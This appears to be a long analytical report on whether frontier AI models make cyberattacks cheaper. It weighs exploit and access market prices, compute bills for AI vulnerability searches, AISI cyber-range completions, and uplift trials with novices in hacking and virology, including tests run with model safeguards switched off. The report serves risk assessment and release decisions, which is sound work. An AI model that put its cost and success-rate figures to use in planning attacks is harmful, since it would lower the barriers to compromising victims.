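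Crowdfense's top offers barely changed between 2024 and early 2026. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that finding valuable flaws has not become a commodity, citing the long rise in broker prices. AISLE sells AI security tools, and the rise it describes began a decade ago, so the paper is weak evidence about the newest models. Crowdfense's early 2026 offers also predate the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April. In October, The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reported that the security company XBOW had built a Chrome attack combining three flaws in six days with AI help. The $250,000 in the headline is about a tenth of what Crowdfense was offering for a Chrome attack. Offers in the millions are unlikely to last if many teams can do this, but one demonstration doesn't show that many can.

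The clearest sign of falling prices is Darkweb IQ's finding that access became 69% cheaper between 2023 and 2026. Chainalysis names AI as one cause, along with the growing trade in passwords that malware has copied from infected computers, which could lower prices even without AI. Darkweb IQ describes much of the new supply as cheap but "operationally constrained", so buyers may also be getting less for their money. Supply seems to have grown. Offers of access to Russian companies rose 20% in January to July 2026, though more slowly than before, according to CNews' *«Дыры» в ИТ-системах российских компаний все чаще выставляют на продажу* (2026).

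The evidence on how often attackers use exploits is mixed:

- Google Cloud linked nine zero-days exploited in 2025 to criminals seeking money, nearly as many as in 2023.
- Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Exploited vulnerabilities were the cause in 18% of cases, down 14 percentage points.
- BI.ZONE found that the share of attacks using vulnerabilities began to rise again in 2026 after a fall in 2025, and suggested that AI might be the reason, according to CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026).
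- TrendAI found that the underground exploit trade had revived since 2021, with lasting demand for N-day exploits. The revival began with the pandemic, before AI could have contributed much.

The number of ransomware attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* reports that payments fell by 8%, but it compares the first count for 2025 with a revised count for 2024. The first count for 2024 was $813 million, almost the same as the $820 million for 2025. More attacks for about the same money could reflect lower costs for attackers, but it could also reflect police action that broke large gangs into small ones, and victims who refused to pay.

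The evidence is stronger that people are finding more flaws, particularly people who report them. Google paid over $17 million for reported flaws in 2025, more than 40% above the previous year. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) describes a steep rise in published vulnerabilities and notes that Apple has paused its reward programme. But a published flaw is not a working exploit, and the increase also helps defenders.

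d'Antoine, who runs a company in the exploit business, expects AI to change how long exploits last as well as how many there are. If several models search the same software, somebody else will soon find the flaw that an attacker has paid for. An exploit that costs $1 million and lasts two years costs $500,000 a year. If the price falls to $400,000 but the exploit lasts only six months, the attacker pays $800,000 a year for the same access. A lower price can therefore go with a higher cost for a spy who needs to keep watching one target. A criminal who needs the exploit for a single weekend simply saves money.

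The data from 2025 and 2026 don't settle whether AI has made attacks cheaper. Access prices may have fallen, but nobody has separated the effect of AI from that of stolen passwords, and no comparable price series for exploits covers the months since April 2026. Market data would also leave out attackers who stop buying because a model now does the work for them, so sales could fall even as attacks increase.

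### How a lab could use prices

If an attacker can reliably buy something for P, then C₀, the attacker's cost without the new model, is at most P, and the ratio C₁/C₀ in the cost rule is at least C₁/P. Suppose a new model can break into small companies for $300 each, and access of the same quality sells for $439. The ratio is then at least 0.68, so the model saves the attacker at most about a third on that step.

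A low market price is therefore a good reason to think a release would add little, but a high price is a much weaker reason to withhold, because the attacker may have a cheaper method that nobody has priced, such as phishing an employee. A lab that substitutes P for C₀ will tend to overestimate how much its model saves attackers.

The lab also has to check whether the attacker could buy at that price. A broker's published offer is what the broker pays its suppliers, and its customers presumably pay more. Crowdfense sells only to institutional clients, so a ransomware gang can't buy its iPhone exploits for $7 million or any other price. A model able to produce such an exploit would give that gang something it couldn't buy. Forum prices apply to a wider range of buyers, after the lab adjusts them for fraud.

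The lab could watch for price changes after a release. Beforehand, it would choose some goods that it expects the model to make cheaper, such as exploits for web software, and others that it expects the model to affect little, such as money laundering. If prices fell only in the first group, that would suggest AI was the cause. The lab would have to count sales as well as adverts, and follow the same forums throughout, because Rapid7's averages changed so much when it added new ones. It would still struggle to tell its own model's effect from a competitor's.

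Payments to access brokers might give the earliest warning. Chainalysis finds that surges in these payments tend to come about 30 days before ransom payments rise and gangs publish data from more victims. If the model runs on the lab's own servers, a month gives the lab enough time to tighten safeguards or restrict access. If the lab has published the weights, it can warn defenders but can't withdraw the model.

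## What the same work costs with an AI model

An attacker with a capable model can pay for computing and have the model do some of the work, instead of buying every exploit from someone else. Several labs and government testers have published what such work cost them. These figures are hard to interpret without the number of runs they cover, because many runs find nothing useful.

### Finding flaws and writing exploits

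Carlini and colleagues published the most detailed cost figures when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. To search a program for flaws, they started many copies of the model, each focused on a different part of the code. Each copy's attempt counts as one run. They also had the model turn known Linux flaws into exploits that would give an ordinary user full control of a machine.

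| Task | Runs | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search OpenBSD, an operating system | About 1,000 | Under $20,000 | One critical flaw and several dozen other findings |
| Search FFmpeg, the video library | Several hundred | About $10,000 | Several important flaws |
| First Linux exploit | Not published | Under $1,000 | Working exploit in half a day |
| Second Linux exploit | Not published | Under $2,000 | Working exploit in under a day |

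The Linux bills cover less of the work because other people had already found and fixed those flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known flaws. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Carlini and colleagues described the two exploits that best showed what the model could do, so their bills may not be typical. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the average cost per working exploit is less than twice the cost of an attempt, because more than half of the attempts succeeded.

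Even a long search may not produce the kind of exploit an attacker wants. After several thousand scans of Linux, the model had found flaws that an attacker could reach from another machine, but it couldn't exploit any of them. It did build nearly a dozen working exploits by combining flaws, but these help only someone who already has an account on the machine. Carlini and colleagues don't report what the Linux scans cost. If they cost the same as the runs on OpenBSD, which averaged up to $20 each, 3,000 scans would cost up to $60,000.

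### The hindsight error

The run that found the critical OpenBSD flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known which of the 1,000 runs would succeed. The price of finding the flaw should therefore include all the runs, which together cost up to 400 times as much.

The formula c/p from the discussion of repeated attempts avoids this mistake. A run costs up to $20 (c) and has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success (p), so the expected cost of a success is up to $20,000. If another search had the same odds, an attacker would need about 690 runs ($14,000) for an even chance of success and 2,300 runs ($46,000) for a 90% chance. These figures are rough, because p is estimated from a single success and runs that start in different parts of a program don't have equal chances of succeeding.

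A lab can also overstate the cost by attributing the full $20,000 to one flaw, since the money paid for several dozen other findings too. If there were 40 in all, the average cost was at most $500 each. That average is relevant to a defender who wants to fix everything, but an attacker usually needs a flaw that does a particular job. The critical OpenBSD flaw lets someone crash a machine, which is useful for sabotage but not for stealing files. A thief could have paid for the same search and found nothing usable. So a lab should divide the total cost, including spending on abandoned targets, by the number of results that the particular attacker could use.

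Tests give a better estimate of p when the model may fail to break the targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, on 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and devices. The model solved 19, and none of the nine hardest. If every challenge cost the same to attempt, counting only the 19 successes would leave out about nine-tenths of the spending.

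### When the bill itself keeps attackers out

Some work may cost much more. A model might need, say, $100,000 of computing to find a serious weakness in a new encryption method that experts have spent years checking.

Very few people could do this work, so the model would replace expertise that most attackers can't hire at any price. But the work would still cost well over the median ransom of about $60,000, and the attacker has to pay before knowing whether a weakness exists. An ordinary ransomware gang would do better to spend the money on stolen passwords. An intelligence agency could easily afford the work, but it may already employ cryptographers and would mainly save time.

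The ratio C₁/C₀ in the cost rule can therefore fall very far while an attack remains too expensive for most criminals, so a lab also has to ask which attackers can afford C₁.

### "The Last Ones": a cost curve for a whole attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far models get in a longer attack with a given amount of computing. The target is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI limits each run to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for.

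Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Later results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's system card, and a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Full completions | Average steps completed |
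|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 2 or 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026, open weights) | None | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, open weights) | 1 of 10 | 17 |

AISI reports 3 completions for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports 2. Differences that small mean little with only ten runs. Even 7 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate between about 35% and 93%.

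A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Neither model finished the attack. AISI doesn't give a price per run for the models that did finish it, so suppose each run cost $500. If 7 runs in 10 succeeded, each completed attack would cost about $710. If only 1 in 10 did, it would cost $5,000, the same as 20 hours of an expert's time at the $500,000 salary Rodriguez and colleagues assumed. A model that usually fails may therefore be no cheaper than a person, even if each attempt costs a tenth as much.

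### What a larger budget buys

More tokens help, but with diminishing returns. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual on sets of shorter hacking tasks. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In symbols, the success rate with a budget of T tokens is roughly

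P(T) = a + b log₂ T

where b is the gain from each doubling. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, which tended to level off. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The runs were still cheap, at about $10 on average and never more than $60. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million.

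A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean a lower cost per success. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt uses its full budget, a success takes an average of 40 million tokens at the smaller budget and about 167 million at the larger one, which makes each success about four times as expensive.

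The formula also gives the budget with the lowest cost per success. The number of tokens used per success is T/P(T), which is lowest when P(T) = b/ln 2. In AISI's example, b is about 5.4 percentage points, so the cost per success is lowest at a budget of about 3 million tokens, where the success rate is just under 8%. AISI's measurements on difficult tasks follow the same general pattern, with the cost per success first falling as budgets grew, then rising as models spent tokens on runs that had already gone wrong.

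An attacker who can retry freely should therefore make many short attempts, while one who expects a single chance should pay for a long one. But retrying doesn't help with a task the model never solves on a small budget, and an average over many tasks can hide this. A lab that tests only with small budgets may conclude that the model can't do such a task when an attacker could get it done for $50.

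### What the bills leave out

Somebody has to build the software that starts the runs, gives the model its tools and collects the results. This is a one-off cost and needn't be large, since Anthropic's instruction roughly asked the model to find a flaw in the program. But a month's work by a specialist paid $500,000 a year costs about $42,000, more than twice the OpenBSD bill. Spread over 20 searches, that is about $2,100 each.

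Checking the findings also costs money. Anthropic paid contractors to review reports before sending them to software makers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reviewed reports. This expense falls more heavily on defenders, since an attacker needs only one working exploit and can check it by trying it on a test machine.

Live defences could change the figures much more. "The Last Ones" has no defenders responding to the attack, and a model is not penalised for setting off alerts. It also gives every model the same way into the network, so the figures exclude the cost of getting in. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the results as a proxy for capability, not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. A second simulated network, "Doing Life", has antivirus software on every machine. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it, though it reached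 step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders.

Models seem to be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at other parts of an attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra, OpenAI's newer model, succeeded every time in network attack exercises, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% for evasion, against Sol's 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model built a complete attack on a hardened browser in tests led by OpenAI's own experts.

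The bills also apply only if the model complies with requests. UK AISI / CAISI tested closed US models with their safeguards switched off, and OpenAI's results for Astra reflect the access OpenAI gives to selected defenders. A criminal with an ordinary account would lose time to refusals and might lose the account. Kimi K3's safeguards, by contrast, didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the tests.

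Finally, an attacker who controls a network still has to extort the victim or sell what they find, then launder the proceeds. Smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, are a partial exception because an exploit can take the funds directly, though the thief still has to launder them. Cheng and colleagues tested models on simulations of 12 smart contracts that attackers had exploited in 2026. Mythos Preview exploited every one, for a simulated total of $35 million.

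Other omissions can make the bills too high. RAND saw one model build on progress another model had already made against a target, which saved time and money. Attackers may also pay less than the listed price for computing, for example by using stolen API keys.

### Comparing bills with market prices

A market price P sets an upper limit on C₀. A computing bill B normally sets a lower limit on C₁, because it leaves things out. So C₁/C₀ is at least B/P, and a lab that simply divides the bill by the price will make its model look more dangerous than it is. (Stolen computing is an exception, since C₁ can then be lower than B.)

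The two figures are also comparable only if they are for the same product, and often they aren't. The second Linux exploit cost under $2,000, about 98% less than the average of $100,000 that sellers on criminal forums ask for exploits that run code on someone else's machine. But the Linux exploit works only for someone who already has an account on an unpatched machine, while many of the forum exploits are zero-days, which have no patch yet. The prices exploit brokers pay also cover secrecy and years of use, which computing costs don't include.

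"The Last Ones" is easier to combine with market prices because it starts where an access broker's job ends. Access costs $439 on Darkweb IQ's average, and a run is assumed to cost $500. If each failure alerts the victim and the attacker has to buy access to another company, a success costs ($439 + $500)/p on average, where p is the success rate. That is about $1,340 at a success rate of 70% and $9,390 at 10%. The success rate would probably be lower against real defenders, but nobody has published a figure for it.

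### How quickly costs fall

The best way to measure a change in cost is to give successive models the same tasks. Cheng and colleagues tested models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known software flaws, with two hours for each flaw and some security protections switched off. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, wrote working exploits for 15 of them using the intended flaw. Mythos Preview, announced in April, did so for 157. Including failed attempts, that is at most about 120 hours of running time per exploit for the older model and about 11 for the newer one. The cost in dollars may have fallen less, because an hour of the newer model may cost more.

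Another set, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of them, while earlier Claude models achieved it on none. By September, Astra had a perfect score. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it repeated the test with 20 more recent flaws. Astra still succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer output tokens.

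AISI tests models on a broader set of tasks, with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. It measures the length of task, in hours of expert work, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, and did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits precisely.

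The price of a given number of tokens depends on the model, however. The same 100 million tokens cost $85 with Opus 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that got less far on "The Last Ones". It is fairer to compare models that get equally far. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on this test less than seven months after Opus 4.5 came out, at an estimated $46 a run instead of $85. That is a fall of 46%, or about 65% a year if it continued at the same rate.

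One pair of models is weak evidence for how fast costs fall, and difficult work may not become cheaper as fast as routine work. But if the cost of the hypothetical attack on an encryption method fell by 65% a year, it would drop from $100,000 to $35,000 after one year and about $12,000 after two. Many more criminals could afford that, so a lab that relies on high computing costs to keep attackers out would have to measure those costs again every few months.

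## What trials with people show about expertise and time

When a model does nearly all the work of an attack, the computing bill shows what the attack costs. Many attackers would instead use a model as a helper, and their savings would depend on how much more they can do with it than without it. Researchers measure that difference in uplift trials.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign people to do the same tasks with or without a model, then compare how many in each group succeed, how long they take and how good their work is. The group without the model usually keeps ordinary internet access, since an attacker would have that anyway.

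Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. At a 2026 hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*), but strong teams may have adopted AI sooner. At an earlier contest, NeuroGrid, about 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams (Help Net Security, *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*). The AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. AI may help weak players most, or the human-only field may have included many casual entrants who barely tried. The data fit both explanations because teams chose whether to use AI.

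### From uplift to cost

If a model saves time without changing the chance of success, the money saved is the hours saved multiplied by the wage. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that allows this calculation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave participants eight working hours to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster, and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

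The value of those 3.6 hours depends on how much the person working earns. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) uses a rate of $60 an hour for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The time is worth $216 at that rate, and about $900 at the $500,000 salary in Google DeepMind's survey of attack costs, which is roughly $250 an hour.

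Usually both the time and the success rate change. If an attempt takes t hours at a wage of w and succeeds with probability p, the labour cost of one success is wt/p on average. With the same wage throughout, the ratio in the cost rule becomes

C₁/C₀ = (t₁/t₀) × (p₀/p₁)

where 0 stands for work without the new model and 1 for work with it. A model that halves the time and doubles the success rate cuts the labour cost to a quarter. The computing bill then has to go back on top.

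The wage can also change if a novice with a model can do what used to require an expert. Suppose a job takes an expert 20 hours at $250 an hour, or $5,000. A novice with a model who needs 40 hours at $30 an hour does it for $1,200. An attacker who couldn't find an expert can now get the job done too. So it helps to know what skill level a novice reaches with a model, as well as how many hours the model saves. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades cybersecurity tasks by the experience they typically require, from less than a year for an apprentice to ten years or more for an expert. Models began completing expert-level tasks in 2025, but that doesn't show what level a novice reaches with their help.

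### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest trial in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran between June and August 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Earlier studies by OpenAI and RAND had only asked people for written plans.

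Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used a model.

The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks.

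| Measure | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core set, as assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.15 |
| Core set, as forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.25 |
| Core set, actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The difference on the core set was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If attempts take equally long in both groups, the labour cost of a success is divided by this ratio. The result is therefore consistent with a model that cuts the cost to 0.38 times its old level or one that raises it to 4.2 times that level.

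The range is wide because very few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the completion rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was no effect.

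The other measures suggest that the models helped a little. People with models had more success on four of the five tasks, though the difference wasn't significant on any single task when everyone was counted. They grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When four of the tasks were divided into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The significant result among regular attenders also needs some caution, because leaving out dropouts can undo the balance that random assignment created.

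The trial also left out some of the work a real attacker would have to do. The laboratory was already equipped, the materials were in stock, and participants did the tasks separately without combining them into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Trials on hacking tasks

Few trials have measured attack skills in this way. RAND ran the largest for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that 157 people, half of them with AI, attempted three attack chains. Those with AI used the models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as chatbots.

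On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences, including those in speed, were not statistically significant.

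The value of an 18-point gain to an attacker depends on the novices' starting success rate. A rise from 5% to 23% would cut the labour cost of a success by 78%, but a rise from 50% to 68% would cut it by only 26%. The speed figures cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices to finish, they were probably slow, so the true gain in speed could be larger than 2.2.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on. Refusals held people back. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. An attacker using an open-weight model without safeguards would lose less time to refusals.

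*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied one skill, reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers and defenders both need this skill to find flaws. The 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two challenges and had AI help on one, chosen at random. The researchers divided each person's score for understanding the program by the time they took. With AI, the novices' rate rose by about 98% and matched the experts' rate, so a novice needed about half as long to reach the same understanding.

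The experts gained little, and sometimes did worse because the model reported flaws that didn't exist. This is good evidence that AI can replace some expertise, but the task was narrow. There were only two challenges, participants couldn't run the programs they were studying, and understanding a program falls far short of breaking into it.

AI also helps defenders. In a controlled study by Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025), *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, 58 people tried to spot phishing emails or network intrusions. With AI help, they raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions.

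### Exploits overnight

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without security training got working exploits from Mythos Preview overnight. This is the most striking story about novices, but it didn't come from a trial.

This shows that such a person can succeed, but not how often. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many engineers tried, how many requests failed, or what the same people could have done with an older model. If three requests in four worked, an exploit is 75 times cheaper than if three in 300 did. Engineers at an AI company are also unusual novices, because they understand software, use these models every day, and have an employer that pays for the computing.

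The story is still believable because Mythos Preview needs so little help. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic's researchers also built software that lets Mythos Preview turn flaws into exploits with no human involvement. If the model can do that, it hardly matters whether the person who starts it has any training. So the story adds little to what the tests already show.

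Evidence from real attacks suggests the opposite. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that Selena Larson of the security company Proofpoint sees attackers who rely on AI making many mistakes, and little sign that their attacks have become more sophisticated. Both kinds of evidence are selective, because Anthropic had reason to describe its model's successes and security companies mostly see the attackers who get noticed.

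### Why trials and benchmarks diverge

Scores on biology benchmarks had led many people to expect more from the laboratory trial. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices working entirely on a screen were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

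Hong and colleagues used models of the same generation and estimated a factor of 1.42. The two ranges don't even overlap, although accuracy on questions and success in a laboratory aren't the same thing. (Zhang and colleagues' study was also less strict. It had 57 participants, and ten of them alternated between working with and without models instead of being assigned at random.)

Part of the explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Many participants also lacked a workable plan. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyses the chat transcripts and notebooks from one of the harder tasks, which required a correct plan before the hands-on work. Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as requesting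 materials, but only 29 of them worked from a plan that could have succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice. Of those 29 people, 12 (41%) completed the task.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well show more uplift.

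People also fail to get the best out of a model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices using models. The novices must have ignored good answers or asked bad questions. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in how to use AI, but 40% of the group with models never gave a model a picture of their work. More training might help, although people who used the models more heavily were no more successful at growing cells.

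Trial participants differ from real attackers in ways that work in opposite directions, and it's unclear which differences matter more. Paid students are less motivated than someone planning an attack, and they can't hire help or practise for a year. But they also don't have to avoid being caught or find their own equipment. A trial with novices also can't show how much a model helps a skilled attacker, who may be more dangerous to begin with.

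In cybersecurity, agents have made most of these explanations out of date. An agent runs commands itself, so a person no longer has to understand and carry out a chatbot's advice. After its trial, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the operator did little except deal with stuck processes. Participants in the trial had eight hours, which would cost $480 at a professional's rate of $60 an hour, and almost none of them completed the harder chains.

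Agents do well outside such exercises too. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals*, an agent called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten professionals in a test on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour. In December 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network on their own, although AISI had not planted a way in.

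For tasks that agents can finish alone, comparing people with and without a chatbot is no longer a good way to estimate what an attack costs. The computing bill and the agent's success rate give a better estimate. Such comparisons are still useful in biology for now, because a person has to do the laboratory work.

### What a lab can learn from a trial before a release

Trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. RAND took nearly nine months from its first participants to publication, and by then the agents had solved its challenges. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such studies can take months to plan and run. A lab that ran a full trial on every new model would hold each one back for much of a year.

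A lab also can't simply adjust an old result for progress since then, because estimates of the rate of progress change. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost fourfold over the nine months of RAND's study. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that AISI's estimate three months earlier was a doubling every eight months. At that rate, the length would little more than double over the same nine months.

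A trial that finds a large effect stays useful for longer than one that finds none. If novices gained a lot from last year's model, they will probably gain at least as much from this year's, unless the lab has added better safeguards. If they gained nothing from last year's model, we can infer very little about this year's. So Hong and colleagues' result is a poor reason to release a model built in late 2026, though a clear positive result would still be a reason for caution.

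A trial's comparison group matters as much as its date. People with only the internet are the wrong baseline for the cost rule if attackers can already download a capable model. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 25% with the best open-weight model and 30% with the new model, and all attempts take equally long. The new model then cuts the labour cost of a success by two-thirds compared with the internet alone, but by only 17% compared with the open-weight model. A trial meant to inform a release should therefore include a group with the best available substitute, much as METR compared a new model with an older one.

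Labs can also reuse existing trials, because records of how people performed without AI go out of date much more slowly than records of how they performed with a particular model. A lab can run each new model on the same tasks and compare the results, as RAND did with its own challenges. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) uses the data from Basque and colleagues' 48 participants to judge agents that do reverse engineering alone. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a study in which agents and human players attempted the same challenges during a 24-hour contest. A lab could run agents on such tasks within days of finishing a model, and save new trials for work that still needs a person.

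Even a precise measure of uplift does not measure harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

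## From cheaper attacks to more harm

A cheaper attack does not automatically hurt anyone. If a gang carries out the same 100 attacks for half the money, it makes more profit, but its victims lose no more than before. Total harm rises only if attackers try more often, succeed more often or do more damage each time. The expected harm in a year is

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage per success.

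A model can change the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If a model increases the number of attempts by 50%, raises the success rate to 8% and increases the damage per success by 10% by finding more sensitive files, expected harm rises to $132 million. That is 2.6 times as much, although no single factor has doubled.

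The ratio C₁/C₀ in the cost rule reflects a change in the success rate, but it doesn't reflect a change in the damage or how many more attacks people will attempt at the lower cost.

### How many more targets become worth attacking

Suppose an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the attacker gains V from a success. An attacker who wants a profit attacks when p × V exceeds c, or equivalently when V exceeds c/p. If an attempt costs $1,000 and works one time in 20, the attacker will only go after targets worth more than $20,000 to them. If the cost falls to $100, that threshold falls to $2,000.

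The number of new targets depends on how many are worth between $2,000 and $20,000. Many quantities, such as the sizes of companies, roughly follow a power law, so suppose that the number of targets worth more than v is K/vᵃ. K depends on how many targets there are in total, and the exponent a describes how quickly they thin out as their value rises. The number worth attacking is then

K × (p/c)ᵃ

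and a tenfold fall in c multiplies it by 10ᵃ. The table also shows what happens to the combined value of these targets, if the richest one is worth 10,000 times as much as the poorest one that was worth attacking before.

| Exponent a | Targets worth attacking | Their combined value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 3 times as many | Up 0.7% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Up 25% |
| 2 | 100 times as many | 10 times as much |

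The combined value of the targets worth attacking grows more slowly than their number because each new target is worth less than the old ones. When a is 0.5, nearly all the value is in a few rich targets that were already worth attacking at the old cost. When a is 2, most of the value is in small targets that become worth attacking only at the new cost.

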